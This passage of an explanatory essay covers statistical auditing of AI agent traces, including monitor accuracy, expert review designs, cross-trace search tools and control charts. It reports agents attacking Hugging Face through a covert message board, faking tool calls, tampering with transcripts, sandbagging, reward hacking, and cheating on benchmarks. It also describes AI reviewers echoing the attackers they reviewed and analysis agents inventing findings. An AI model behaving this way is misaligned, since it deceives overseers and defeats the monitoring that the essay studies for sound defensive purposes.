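METR chose the 5% false-positive rate because it estimated that its staff could handle about that many false alarms during an evaluation. Another company using the same threshold on its own traces would probably get a different rate. Even within MALT, a 5% rate measured on 1,014 benign transcripts has a margin of error of about 1.3 points, more than the 0.8-point rise that would look like the company's drift. METR's main results also leave out transcripts with other kinds of odd behaviour, which are harder than benign ones to distinguish from the target behaviour. Real work contains many such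 borderline cases, so reviewers may raise more false alarms on it.

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) reran the tests a year later with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They kept the prompt as close to METR's original as they could. At a 5% false positive rate, the strongest reviewers now caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging, though the sandbagging figure was barely higher than the best reviewer's in 2025.

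The difference may arise because reward hacking shows up in an agent's actions, while some kinds of sandbagging appear only in its reasoning. When METR hid the reasoning from its reviewers, they became noticeably worse at detecting sandbagging, but their detection of reward hacking barely changed, though few of the reward-hacking runs had visible reasoning to hide.

### Estimating a rate and catching every case

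Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but aren't a feasible way to catch nearly every case. The company's figures support the second conclusion. Its reviewer misses 40 of the 200 defects in an ordinary week, and lowering the threshold would catch more of them but also add to the 490 false alarms.

The second part holds for common behaviour but not for rare behaviour. The table shows what happens if the company assumes a false positive rate of 5% when the real rate is 6%, with sensitivity fixed at 80%.

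| True rate | Share of flags that are right, at 5% false positives | Corrected estimate if the false-positive rate is really 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 21.1% |
| 2% | 25% | 3.3% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.4% |

An error of one percentage point hardly matters when a fifth of the traces contain the behaviour. At a true rate of 2%, the same error creates an apparent drift larger than the one the company is looking for, and at 0.1% it makes the estimate fourteen times too high. Reviewers do well on MALT partly because METR included so much misbehaviour in it. About 62% of the human-reviewed transcripts are labelled with some behaviour of concern, and METR cautions against treating such frequencies as the rates at which agents misbehave in practice.

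Naagarajan and Streif recommend using monitors for rare failures to rank runs for human review, not to replace that review. The company can follow this advice by paying experts to review the flagged runs.

### Experts check the flagged traces

In a *two-stage design*, a model reads a random sample of traces and experts check only the ones it flags. The company counts the defects the experts confirm. If the experts make no mistakes, they reject every false positive, so the confirmed rate equals the true rate times the model's sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 80%, the confirmed rate rises from 1.6% to 2.4% when the true rate rises from 2% to 3%.

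The sample-size formula now gives about 1,760 model reads. Around 120 of those traces will need expert review, so the total cost is $1,760 plus $6,000, or nearly $8,000. This is slightly more than the $6,900 for model reads alone, but the audit needs only a quarter as many traces. A rise in false positives no longer distorts the estimate and only gives the experts more to read.

The design relies on the model's sensitivity staying constant. If it falls from 80% to 53% as the defect rate rises from 2% to 3%, the confirmed rate stays at 1.6% and the company sees no change. Both changes could happen on the same day if the company gives its agents a new model. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports on an analysis of this risk by researchers at the University of Oxford and the organisation SaferAI. A new model behaves differently as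 soon as it goes live, but the monitor keeps applying the old model's rules until someone updates them.

Planting known defects among the traces is a cheaper way to measure the model's sensitivity than having experts read traces it didn't flag. Only about 1 in 230 unflagged traces contains a defect, so experts would have to read some 2,300 of them to find ten missed defects, at a cost of $117,000.

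Experts make mistakes too. Agents usually hand over code with their own account of what they did and why, and the Oxford and SaferAI researchers warn that reviewers tend to go along with that account. The company could have its experts judge the work before reading the agent's explanation. It could also mix in some unflagged traces without telling the experts which ones were flagged, because an expert who knows that a model flagged a trace may look for something to confirm the flag.

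Expert time is also scarce. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI uses a model to review about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, usually about half an hour after the work is done. At Anthropic, people review roughly thirty summaries a week from a layered monitoring system. At that pace, the company's 120 expert checks would take four weeks.

### Correcting a large model sample with a small expert one

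*Prediction-powered inference* avoids having to know the model's error rates in advance. The model reads a large sample of *N* traces, and an expert reads a small random sample of *n* traces that the model has also judged. The difference between their verdicts on the small sample corrects the model's rate on the large one:

estimate = (1/*N*) × Σ *f*(*X*_*i*) + (1/*n*) × Σ (*Y*_*j* − *f*(*X*_*j*))

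Here *f*(*X*) is 1 if the model flags trace *X* and 0 if it doesn't, and *Y* is 1 if the expert finds a defect and 0 otherwise. The first sum covers the large sample and the second covers the small one.

Suppose the model flags 6.5% of the week's 10,000 traces. An expert reads 200 at random and finds 5 defects, while the model flagged 16 of the same 200. The correction is (5 − 16)/200, or −5.5%, which lowers the estimate from 6.5% to 1.0%. The estimate is right on average whatever errors the model makes, provided the expert is right and the small sample is random. If the model's sensitivity drops, its disagreements with the expert in the next sample reflect the new level.

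For the company's drift, however, the basic version gives a less precise estimate than ignoring the model. The expert's 200 reads alone give a standard error of 0.99 percentage points, and including the model's flags raises it to about 1.6 points. The model disagrees with the expert on about 5.3% of traces, while only 2% contain a defect, so the correction varies more from trace to trace than the expert's labels do.

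A refined version gives the model's flags a weight, λ:

estimate = expert's rate + λ × (model's rate in the large sample − model's rate in the small sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the model. The best value here is about 0.24, which changes the estimate in the example to about 2.1% and lowers the standard error to 0.90 percentage points. This estimate is as precise as one from about 243 expert reads without the model. The company would pay $10,000 for model reads to save around $2,000 of expert time.

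The method works much better for common behaviour, which again supports using model reviewers to measure it. If 20% of traces contained the behaviour and the model had the same error rates, the method would make 200 expert reads as precise as about 385, by the basic formula.

For rare defects, the company can get a more precise estimate from the same flags by treating them as strata, as it did with risky and routine code. If the model has read the whole week, the most efficient split of 200 expert reads is about 63 flagged traces and 137 unflagged ones, with each group weighted by its share of the week. The standard error falls to 0.63 points, equivalent to about 495 ordinary random reads. This design doesn't assume a constant sensitivity, because experts still read some unflagged traces. But each missed defect they find carries a large weight, as with the routine tasks earlier. Here it represents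 about 68 tasks.

### Auditing the Hugging Face attack

All these corrections require someone to establish whether a trace contains the fault. An investigation in the summer of 2026 showed how hard that is when the traces are very long. In July, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, when roughly 1,200 of them began communicating through an unauthorised message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked.

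For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Two of them worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries to examine. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and one person reading at an ordinary speed would need about 50 hours for each million.

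Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, using about $400,000 in free credits. That comes to roughly $300 per transcript, although part of it paid for work on the message board. The model searched every transcript twelve times, each time for a particular behaviour, such as deceiving humans or tampering with records. It listed relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the highest-rated entries and random samples, and wrote up their conclusions.

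The investigators had no measurement of what share of cases their sweeps caught. An early search for deception missed that agents had faked some of the tool calls in their own transcripts. A later sweep specifically for tampering found 96 transcripts with faked calls, about 7% of the total, but it missed cases the investigators already knew about, so they reported "at least 96". Assuming no false positives, the real number would be 120 if the sweep caught 80% of such transcripts and 192 if it caught half.

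The definition of the behaviour mattered even more. One sweep found that at least 20% of agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer.

People could do little to check this work. Short excerpts were hard to understand out of context, and the agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, often without highlighting what mattered. Wijk and colleagues write that they had to defer substantially to the agents. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

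Checks worked better on questions whose answers someone could look up. To test whether they had all the relevant transcripts, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and had an agent search for whoever wrote each one. On the second visit, this kind of test suggested that their 285 transcripts covered only a minority of the activity, and a larger test by OpenAI put the share at roughly 30%. OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. When they repeated the test, the agent identified a likely author for 99 of the 100 messages. The investigators also reconstructed the time of each action, and OpenAI gave them the true times of 20 actions for comparison. No such reference existed for judging whether an agent had meant to deceive someone.

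In *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, Reed Albergotti (2026), technology editor at the news site Semafor, treated the investigation as a test of whether people can use AI to counter dangerous AI, and judged that it "came up short". That seems fair for claims about motives and deception, where the investigators themselves doubted their tools. But they also say that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time they had, and the broad account of who took part is based on message records that they could trace to individual agents.

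### Reviewers that resemble the agents they review

The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face under an innocent-looking description. The agent that analysed the transcript didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the attacker had approval from "the board", which meant the other agents on the message board.

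About 5% of the agents in the attack were themselves GPT-5.6 Sol, and almost all the rest were an unreleased OpenAI research model. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, later wrote that the reviewing agents were about as capable as the ones they reviewed. The investigators saw no specific evidence that their reviewers lied, but weren't confident they would have detected lying.

This case doesn't establish that models review related models more leniently, because nobody gave the same transcripts to an unrelated model for comparison. MALT offers only indirect evidence. METR told its reviewers which model had produced each transcript when they looked for sandbagging, and saw no difference in their performance. That is evidence against simple favouritism towards a named model, but it doesn't test for shared blind spots. If an agent misreads a date format because of something in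 its training, a reviewer with similar training may misread it in the same way, even without knowing which model produced the transcript.

Shared blind spots would make sensitivity lowest for the defects the agent is most prone to. They could also hide drift. If the company moves its agents to a newer model from the same family as its reviewer, the flagged rate may fall because the reviewer misses more of the defects. The company could test for this by having experts label a few hundred traces from each agent model and comparing the sensitivity of two unrelated reviewers on them. A random sample of that size would contain too few defects, so the company would have to choose traces that either reviewer flagged and add some with planted defects.

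However, an unrelated reviewer may not be available. Hall and Thompson wanted to include Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 in their tests, but both models refused to label the transcripts under METR's prompt. Filters against cyberattacks also hindered the Hugging Face investigators until OpenAI gave them access to GPT-5.6 Sol without those filters. An auditor who leaves out every trace that a reviewer refuses to read could lose many of the traces that involve hacking.

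## Searching many records together for patterns no single one shows

A reviewer who judges every trace correctly can still miss a fault that is visible only when two traces are compared. Suppose only two of the invented company's engineers, Ana and Ben, can repair its payment system, and a company rule requires one of them to be on duty at all times. Agents handle leave requests. On Tuesday, one agent approves Ana's request for the Friday of the following week, and on Wednesday another agent approves Ben's request for the same Friday. Both engineers had leave available, and both agents followed the procedure for a single request, so a reviewer who reads either trace alone will rightly pass it. But nobody will be available to repair the payment system that Friday.

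The two traces form a *witness set*, a group of traces that together show a rule was broken although each looks harmless alone. Witness sets can be much larger. If a project may spend $5,000 without a manager's approval, ten agents can break that limit by each ordering $600 of supplies. Nobody intended harm in either example, but a user who wants a model's help with something forbidden can deliberately get the same effect by splitting the work into many ordinary-looking requests.

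### Why single-trace scores can't find them

A company might hope to find witness sets by having a model score each trace for suspicion and then averaging the scores over groups of traces. The leave requests show why this fails. Ana and Ben can each be away on Friday or on Monday, which gives four possible approvals. Two pairs break the rule, namely both engineers away on Friday and both away on Monday. The pairs with different days are harmless. If *s* is the score of a trace, the scores of the two bad pairs add up to

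[*s*(Ana Fri) + *s*(Ben Fri)] + [*s*(Ana Mon) + *s*(Ben Mon)]

and those of the two harmless pairs add up to

[*s*(Ana Fri) + *s*(Ben Mon)] + [*s*(Ana Mon) + *s*(Ben Fri)]

Both lines contain the same four numbers. Whatever scores the model gives, the bad pairs have the same average score as the harmless ones, so no threshold can flag both bad pairs and pass both harmless ones. Using the highest score in each pair instead of the average doesn't help. To pass both harmless pairs, all four scores would have to be below the threshold, and then the bad pairs would pass too. A more capable model reading one trace at a time would have the same problem, because the fault is that two dates match.

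Adding up weak evidence revealed the drift from 2% to 3% because each defect was slightly more likely at the higher rate. An approved leave request carries no such evidence, so adding up a thousand of them provides none either.

The alternative is to read traces together, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. The company's 10,000 weekly traces form about 50 million pairs, and checking them all with a model at $1 a pair would cost $50 million. There are about 167 billion groups of three. Any affordable search has to leave most combinations unread, so its success depends on which ones it reads.

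### How Meerkat searches

Meerkat, a search system that Stein, Brown and colleagues published in 2026, makes this choice by combining clustering with an agent that investigates. It first converts each trace into a form that a program can compare with others. The usual form is an *embedding*, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Meerkat then groups similar traces into clusters. The company's leave approvals would probably land in the same cluster, well away from the code changes.

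Next, an agent receives a rule in plain language, such as "one of the two payment engineers must always be on duty", and searches the clusters for traces that break it. After finding Ana's approval, it can look for Ben's. It then judges whether the collection contains a violation and ranks the traces by score for a human reader.

Clustering greatly reduces the number of pairs to compare. If the company's traces fell into 200 clusters of 50, only 245,000 pairs would lie within a cluster, about 0.5% of the total. But members of a witness set may not resemble each other. For example, the traces of the two code changes behind the earlier security hole might describe different parts of the program in different words, and so end up in different clusters. After finding one, the agent would have to think to look for the other.

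Stein and colleagues tested Meerkat on several kinds of misuse, with 50 cases per domain and up to 600 traces per case. They used *average precision* to compare it with a monitor that judged one trace at a time. To calculate this, an evaluator goes down the ranked list of traces and, at each relevant one, notes the share of traces so far that are relevant. The average of those shares is 1 if all the relevant traces come first and close to 0 if they rank below many harmless ones.

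On the most diluted biology cases, where ordinary traces most outnumber the relevant ones, the single-trace monitor's average precision was near zero, while Meerkat's was 0.142. That is a large improvement, but it corresponds to roughly one relevant trace in every seven read, so expert review at $50 a trace would cost about $350 for each relevant one. The expert would also need to see the rest of the set, because someone shown only Ben's approval would find nothing wrong with it, even if it were ranked first.

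On one hard case, Meerkat succeeded in 10% of its runs at first and in 50% when it used 13 times as many reasoning tokens. Thirteen of the shorter runs would use about as many reasoning tokens as one long run, and would have about a 75% chance of at least one success if the runs are independent. But somebody would then have to pick the right answer out of 13. This is easy for the leave rota, where anyone can compare two dates, and much harder if the answer is a claim about what a group of users meant to do.

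These success rates also mean that a search that finds nothing is limited evidence that no violation exists. Suppose Meerkat never raises a false alarm, and a manager initially puts the chance of a violation as hard to find as this one at 50%. If a short run finds nothing, that chance falls only to 47%. If a long run finds nothing, it falls to 33%. Stein and colleagues also found that an adversary who knows how the search works could cut its performance about tenfold.

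### Cheating that earlier audits missed

Stein and colleagues also ran Meerkat on records of real evaluations, including CyBench, a set of hacking exercises that developers use to measure what AI agents can do. Meerkat found cheating in 16 of the 464 CyBench runs that had counted as successes, or 3.4%, about four times earlier estimates.

It had a larger effect on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks. The developers of the top entry had given their agent answers. When Stein and colleagues discounted these, the agent's score fell from 81.8% to 71.7%, and it dropped from first place to fourteenth. About one in eight of its successes had depended on the answers.

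A single trace may contain enough to prove this kind of cheating, so the evidence isn't always a witness set in the strict sense. Reading many traces together still helps. A hint in an agent's instructions can look like good preparation in one run, but hints that contain the answers to task after task are hard to explain innocently. Other agents' attempts at the same task also show what an honest solution looks like.

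### Grouping records without a rule

Someone has to write down the rule before Meerkat can be used, and nobody at the company would have written one about payment engineers unless they had already thought of the problem. Several other tools start from the records instead and show an analyst what is in them.

The best-documented system for finding patterns across many records is Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) built to study conversations with Anthropic's models. A model first writes a short description of each conversation, such as the task the user asked for. Clio turns these descriptions into embeddings and groups them with *k-means*, a standard algorithm that repeatedly assigns each item to the nearest of a chosen number of centres and moves the centres, until the groups stop changing. Another model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and summary for it.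 Clio then arranges the thousands of groups into a hierarchy that an analyst can browse. On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, it put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for guessing.

In real use, Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules. Staff looked into the accounts, concluded that they were working together to abuse the service, and removed them. Clio found the group without being set up to look for keyword requests, but a person still had to notice that the group was odd. Anthropic treated such groups only as leads and took no automatic action on them.

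Grouping records can also expose mistakes by a per-action check. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score conversations for concern, then compared each group's average score with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged conversations in that group. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers repeatedly flagged requests for help with résumés and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit material. A cluster of similar false alarms shows developers a fault they can fix, which would be hard to identify from a single case. The comparison treats the model's concern score as correct, so it can't expose mistakes that the model and the classifiers share.

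Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of analysing 100,000 conversations at $48.81. At that rate, analysing the company's week of work would cost about $5, but chats are usually far shorter than agent traces. At the company's price of $1 for a model to read a trace, just describing the week's work would cost $10,000. The company could reuse those descriptions for many searches, so later searches would cost much less.

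Clio groups conversations across many users. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced another Anthropic system, which looks closely at one user at a time. In the paper's example, a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website could be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A single request looks the same in both cases. To find the user's overall pattern, a model first condenses each interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred. Hundreds of these summaries then fit into one prompt, and a model uses them to write a report on the pattern, with references to typical interactions that a human can check.

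The model's instructions list known harms and include a direction to flag anything else that is clearly harmful. The model flagged some harmful purchases that the list didn't cover. Anthropic's staff compared the summaries of single interactions with the originals, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether there was harm. Sumers and colleagues call the reports on whole patterns highly reliable in practice, but say their quality is harder to measure.

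Both layers of summary can lose a witness set. An agent's trace might contain the sentence "I assume that the caller has already cleaned this input". The summary "wrote a function to save customer addresses" is accurate and complete enough for most purposes, but it omits the clue to the security hole. The company could reduce this risk by asking for specific details, such as every assumption an agent made about other people's code, but it would then have to know what kind of detail matters, which brings back part of the need for a rule. The way summaries are combined can also split a witness set. If the company wrote one report for each agent, Ana's and Ben's approvals would go into different reports.

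Docent, a more interactive tool from the research laboratory Transluce, searches a collection of agent transcripts for a behaviour that an analyst describes in plain language, and groups the matches. This suits an analyst who has a suspicion but can't yet state it as a precise rule, though it relies on them to ask a good question.

OpenAI published a worked example of "macro evals", in which automatic graders first assess each finished run, for instance on whether the agent consulted the right specialist or asked for human review when it should have. The program then condenses each trace and its findings into a short document and groups the documents to show which problems recur and where in the workflow to look first. The example uses invented orders for electric cars, so it doesn't measure how well the method works on real failures. By default, a group needs at least 24 traces, so the program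 might show that one agent repeatedly overlooks parts shortages, but it would miss a conflict between two approvals that had each passed the per-run graders.

*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Chatrath and Xue, 2026) describes a more ambitious system that combines open-ended discovery with checks across the whole collection. One kind of agent, the Scout, reads small samples of traces and suggests patterns. Another, the Investigator, tests each suggestion on all the traces and estimates how common the pattern is. The agents use code to query the traces in a database, so the collection can be much larger than a model could read at once.

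In one collection of spreadsheet tasks, the agent tried to repair a problem in 17 separate runs by switching on the same Excel setting, and it failed every time. Each attempt looks reasonable on its own, but together they show that the agent keeps using a fix that doesn't work in this environment. If a habit like this caused the company's 100 extra weekly defects, a search for recurring patterns could find the cause as well as the increase. If the extra defects were unrelated small slips, there would be no pattern to find, and only counting would reveal the increase.

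The search also found rarer behaviour. An agent answering factual questions had occasionally downloaded the benchmark's answers instead of doing the research, but not often enough to make the average score look unusual.

Manglik and colleagues evaluated the system themselves, and they work for Scale, which plans to offer it to customers. Engineers who used its reports raised the spreadsheet agent's score by 30.4 percentage points, from 27.0% to 57.4%, while engineers who used reports from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, raised it by 16.2 points. The advantage was smaller in other tests. When a coding agent made the repairs, reports from three systems led to similar final scores, between 81% and 84%. Human experts rated the Scale system's reports about the same overall as those of the next-best system. The results therefore support reading traces together more strongly than they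 support this particular design.

### Why a search doesn't measure a rate

If all 16 cases of cheating that Meerkat found are correct, at least 3.4% of the 464 successful CyBench runs involved cheating. The number of cases Meerkat missed is unknown. Carefully reviewing a random sample of 100 runs would give an estimate of the overall rate and its uncertainty, though the sample would include only three or four of the known cases on average. Meerkat's search is more useful for removing false successes from the scores, because it identifies the specific runs.

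For the same reason, the company can't detect drift by comparing how many cases two searches find. Suppose a search finds 40 instances of some fault in May and 60 in June. The agents may have become worse, or the June search may have used more tokens or found more by chance. In Meerkat's hard case, extra reasoning multiplied the success rate by five on the same records. Running an identical search several times on each month's traces would show how much the results vary by chance. Changing the search tool's model would still make the counts incomparable, just as changing reviewers does.

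The Insights Generator's estimates avoid some of this because the Investigator checks the whole collection for each pattern. But a model still judges the individual traces, so the estimates need the same correction for missed cases and false alarms as any other model reviewer's.

Clio, a tool that groups similar records, can also colour each group on its map by how fast it is growing. If the share of the company's traces in which agents skip a slow test rises from 1% to 4% over two months, an analyst may notice the rise before anyone has classed skipping that test as a defect. The analyst should then assign the traces from both months to the same fixed groups, because clustering each month afresh can move the boundaries and make a group appear to grow when the behaviour hasn't become more common. Once the company has defined the behaviour, it can add skipping the test to the defects that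 experts count in their random sample.

Clio isn't useful for finding a single extreme case, because one case doesn't form a cluster. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that it can't prove that a behaviour is absent. An empty result from any of the other tools doesn't prove this either.

### What pooled records reveal about people

Searching across traces requires one system with access to all of them. The company's traces contain its customers' addresses, its employees' requests for leave and whatever else the agents handled. A reviewer who reads 200 random traces sees a small part of this, while an analyst with a search tool can gather everything in the traces about one person in a few minutes.

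Clio's designers tried to let analysts see patterns across conversations without identifying the people in them. The models that describe conversations and summarise groups of them must leave out private details. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or accounts, and another model removes summaries that still contain private information. When Tamkin and colleagues audited an analysis of 5,000 conversations, they found no private details in the final summaries. Their definition of private details included any that could identify a 15-person business.

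These protections conflict with the search for witness sets. A minimum group size hides small groups, and would hide both halves of the leave conflict. When Anthropic used Clio to look for abuse, it switched off the size limit and the final privacy check and allowed staff to trace results back to accounts. Instead, it let only a small number of authorised people see the results. Anthropic similarly gives hierarchical summaries the same access controls as the original text. This makes sense because a summary accurate enough to identify a click farm can also accurately describe an innocent customer.

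The protections for wider use may be weaker than they look. Using a local copy of Clio and artificial medical chats, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that Clio's published summaries could be made to leak one person's medical history. Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a later pilot in which three outside institutions ran their own studies through the tool, now renamed Anthropic Insights. The institutions were research groups at Stanford and Oxford and the evaluator METR, according to Anthropic's August 2026 appendix. Anthropic commissioned an additional privacy audit, whose testers could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider attackers among the outside researchers or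 their acquaintances, who would have a motive and know about the studies.

They would prefer formal guarantees, which another system, Urania, provides. The best-known kind is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the published result. Tamkin and colleagues found such guarantees hard to apply to Clio's written summaries. A strict limit would also rule out reporting Ana and Ben's conflict, because that result depends entirely on two people's records. Differential privacy therefore suits published statistics about broad use better than an internal search for small witness sets.

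For that internal search, the company can replace each name with a code before it pools the traces, and let only a few investigators look up who the codes stand for. It has to give each person the same code in every trace. If it deleted the names instead, the search would turn up two leave approvals for the same Friday without showing that they were for the only two people who could repair the payment system.

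## Control charts and sequential tests: telling a trend from noise

Suppose the invented company settles on 200 expert reads a week, and the expert makes no mistakes. The expert finds an average of 4 defects a week at the old rate of 2%, and 6 at the new rate of 3%. The standard deviation of the weekly count, the typical size of its chance swings, is about 2, so a single week with 6 or 7 defects is weak evidence that the rate has risen. The company needs a rule that adds up several slightly high weeks without treating every bad week as a trend.

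Factories have used such rules for a century, but few researchers have studied how they work for AI agents. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorts 262 papers on validating agents by their main concern, and puts 105 under behaviour and only 14 under whether a system stays valid over time.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

The acceptance plan described earlier passes a week if 200 reads turn up 7 or fewer defects. It fails about one healthy week in 20, the usual 5% significance level. That rate is tolerable for a single test, but over 52 healthy weeks the chance of at least one failure is 93%.

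Pooling all the data so far and testing the total every week reduces false alarms but doesn't solve the problem. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that any test designed for a fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm if someone repeats it on an endless stream, even when the model never changes. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured this effect in a common method for monitoring the model judges that score language-model products. The method runs an ordinary 5% test on a moving window of recent scores each time a new score arrives. It raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. On streams that did change, 16 of its 60 reported detections came before the change.

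Raising the alarm limit makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones. Statisticians therefore judge a monitoring rule by both the *average time between false alarms* when nothing has changed and the *detection delay*, which is the average time from the start of a change to the alarm. A short detection delay means little unless the average time between false alarms is also reported.

### The Shewhart chart

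Walter Shewhart developed the simplest control chart at Bell Laboratories in the 1920s. Each week the company plots the count *x*_*t* and raises an alarm if

*x*_*t* ≥ limit

The traditional limit is three standard deviations above the baseline, here 4 + 3 × 1.98, or just under 10. Because counts of rare events have a long upper tail, an alarm at 10 or more would go off on average about once every 130 healthy weeks. Raising the threshold to 11 would lengthen that to about 350 weeks.

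After the rate rises to 3%, each week has about a 4% chance of reaching 11 defects, so the chart takes an average of 23 weeks to signal the change. (Both figures treat the counts as Poisson, the usual approximation for rare events. The exact binomial figures are 395 and 25 weeks.) At 100 extra defects a week, the company would accumulate about 2,300 before the alarm.

The chart detects large jumps quickly. If a bad update tripled the defect rate to 6%, the chart would usually raise the alarm in the first or second week. It is slow to detect small changes because it uses only one week's data at a time. Ten weeks in a row with 7 defects would be extremely unlikely at a 2% rate, but the chart would not raise the alarm because no single week reaches 11.

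### The exponentially weighted average

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) carries some of the past forward:

*Z*_*t* = *λx*_*t* + (1 − *λ*)*Z*_*t*−1

The average starts at the baseline of 4. The company chooses *λ* between 0 and 1. If *λ* is 0.1, this week's count has a weight of 10%, last week's has 9%, and the count from two weeks ago has 8.1%. If *λ* is 1, the rule becomes a Shewhart chart.

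Averaging reduces the noise. In the long run, the standard deviation of *Z* is that of a single count times √(*λ*/(2 − *λ*)), which for *λ* = 0.1 is about 0.45 defects. The drift raises the weekly count by 2 defects, which is roughly one standard deviation of a weekly count but more than four standard deviations of the average. The company can therefore put the limit much closer to the baseline. But the average responds slowly, taking about seven weeks to cover half the distance from 4 to 6. A small *λ* works better for detecting small, lasting changes, and a large one for sudden jumps.

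### The cumulative sum

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, goes back to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025), which adapts it to image classifiers, gives the standard form:

*U*_*t* = max(0, *U*_*t*−1 + *x*_*t* − *μ*₀ − *K*)

Here *μ*₀ is the baseline and *K* is an allowance, so only counts clearly above the baseline raise the sum. The best allowance comes from the likelihood ratio in the opening example. For 200 reads with *k* defects, the logarithm of the ratio between "3%" and "2%" is 0.416*k* − 2.05. The company adds this number every week, resets any negative total to zero, and raises the alarm when the total reaches about 5.9. The total rises in a week with 5 or more defects and otherwise falls.

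The table follows the chart through eight invented weeks after the drift.

| Week | Defects | Added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.28 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.03 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.86 | 2.62 |
| 5 | 9 | 1.69 | 4.31 |
| 6 | 4 | −0.39 | 3.92 |
| 7 | 8 | 1.28 | 5.20 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.86 | 6.06 |

The total passes 5.9 in week 8, although no week comes near 11 defects. These weeks were a little worse than average for a 3% defect rate. In an average week at that rate, the total grows by 0.416 × 6 − 2.05, or about 0.44, so it takes roughly 5.9 / 0.44, or about 13 weeks, to reach 5.9. That is ten weeks sooner than the Shewhart chart and avoids about 1,000 defects, with the same 200 reads.

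The floor at zero prevents a long delay in detecting a change. Without it, the total would fall by about 0.39 a week at the 2% rate. After 50 healthy weeks it would stand at −19, and it would then need some 44 weeks at the new rate just to climb back to zero.

The limit of 5.9 comes from a mathematical guarantee of at least *e*^5.9, or about 365, weeks between false alarms on average. This guarantee is very cautious, since a standard approximation that allows for the jumps between weeks puts the real average above 2,000 weeks. With a limit near 4, the chart would raise a false alarm about every 350 weeks and detect the drift in nine or ten, so the 13-week figure understates the chart's advantage. A company can find the right limit by simulating a few thousand years of counts without drift, which takes a computer seconds.

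When the rate jumps from one known value to another, no rule with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case detection delay than this chart. But the company has to guess the new rate in advance. If the rate rises only to 2.4%, a chart set up for 3% still falls slightly in an average week and reaches its limit only by chance, after about 85 weeks.

### Wald's sequential test

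CUSUM builds on a test that Abraham Wald devised for inspecting military supplies during the Second World War. Wald's test answers a single question, such as whether the rate is 2% or 3%, with as few reads as possible. The auditor adds up the same log-likelihood ratio after each trace, without a floor, and stops at either of two boundaries. If *α* is the accepted chance of a false alarm and *β* the accepted chance of missing the change, the boundaries are approximately

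upper: ln((1 − *β*)/*α*)  lower: ln(*β*/(1 − *α*))

For a 5% false-alarm chance and 80% power, the stopping thresholds are 2.77 and −1.56. Wald's formulas give an average of about 860 reads if the rate is 3% and 690 if it is 2%, compared with 1,400 for the fixed sample calculated earlier. The number varies from test to test and can exceed 1,400.

The test suits a company that has just switched models and wants a verdict on the new one. It doesn't suit permanent monitoring, because it stops at the lower boundary and drift may start the week after. CUSUM in effect restarts the test whenever the evidence favours the old rate.

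### Methods that allow a look at any time

CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm. *Anytime-valid* methods offer a stronger guarantee, usually that the chance of ever raising one is at most 5%, no matter how many times the company looks. They use *e-values*. An e-value is a nonnegative number computed from data, and it averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. It works like the payout on a fair $1 bet that something has changed. If a gambler stakes the whole payout on the next bet each time, the payouts multiply. A theorem by Jean Ville shows that if nothing has changed, the chance of the gambler's fortune ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. So the company can look after every trace and raise the alarm when the product of the e-values reaches 20.

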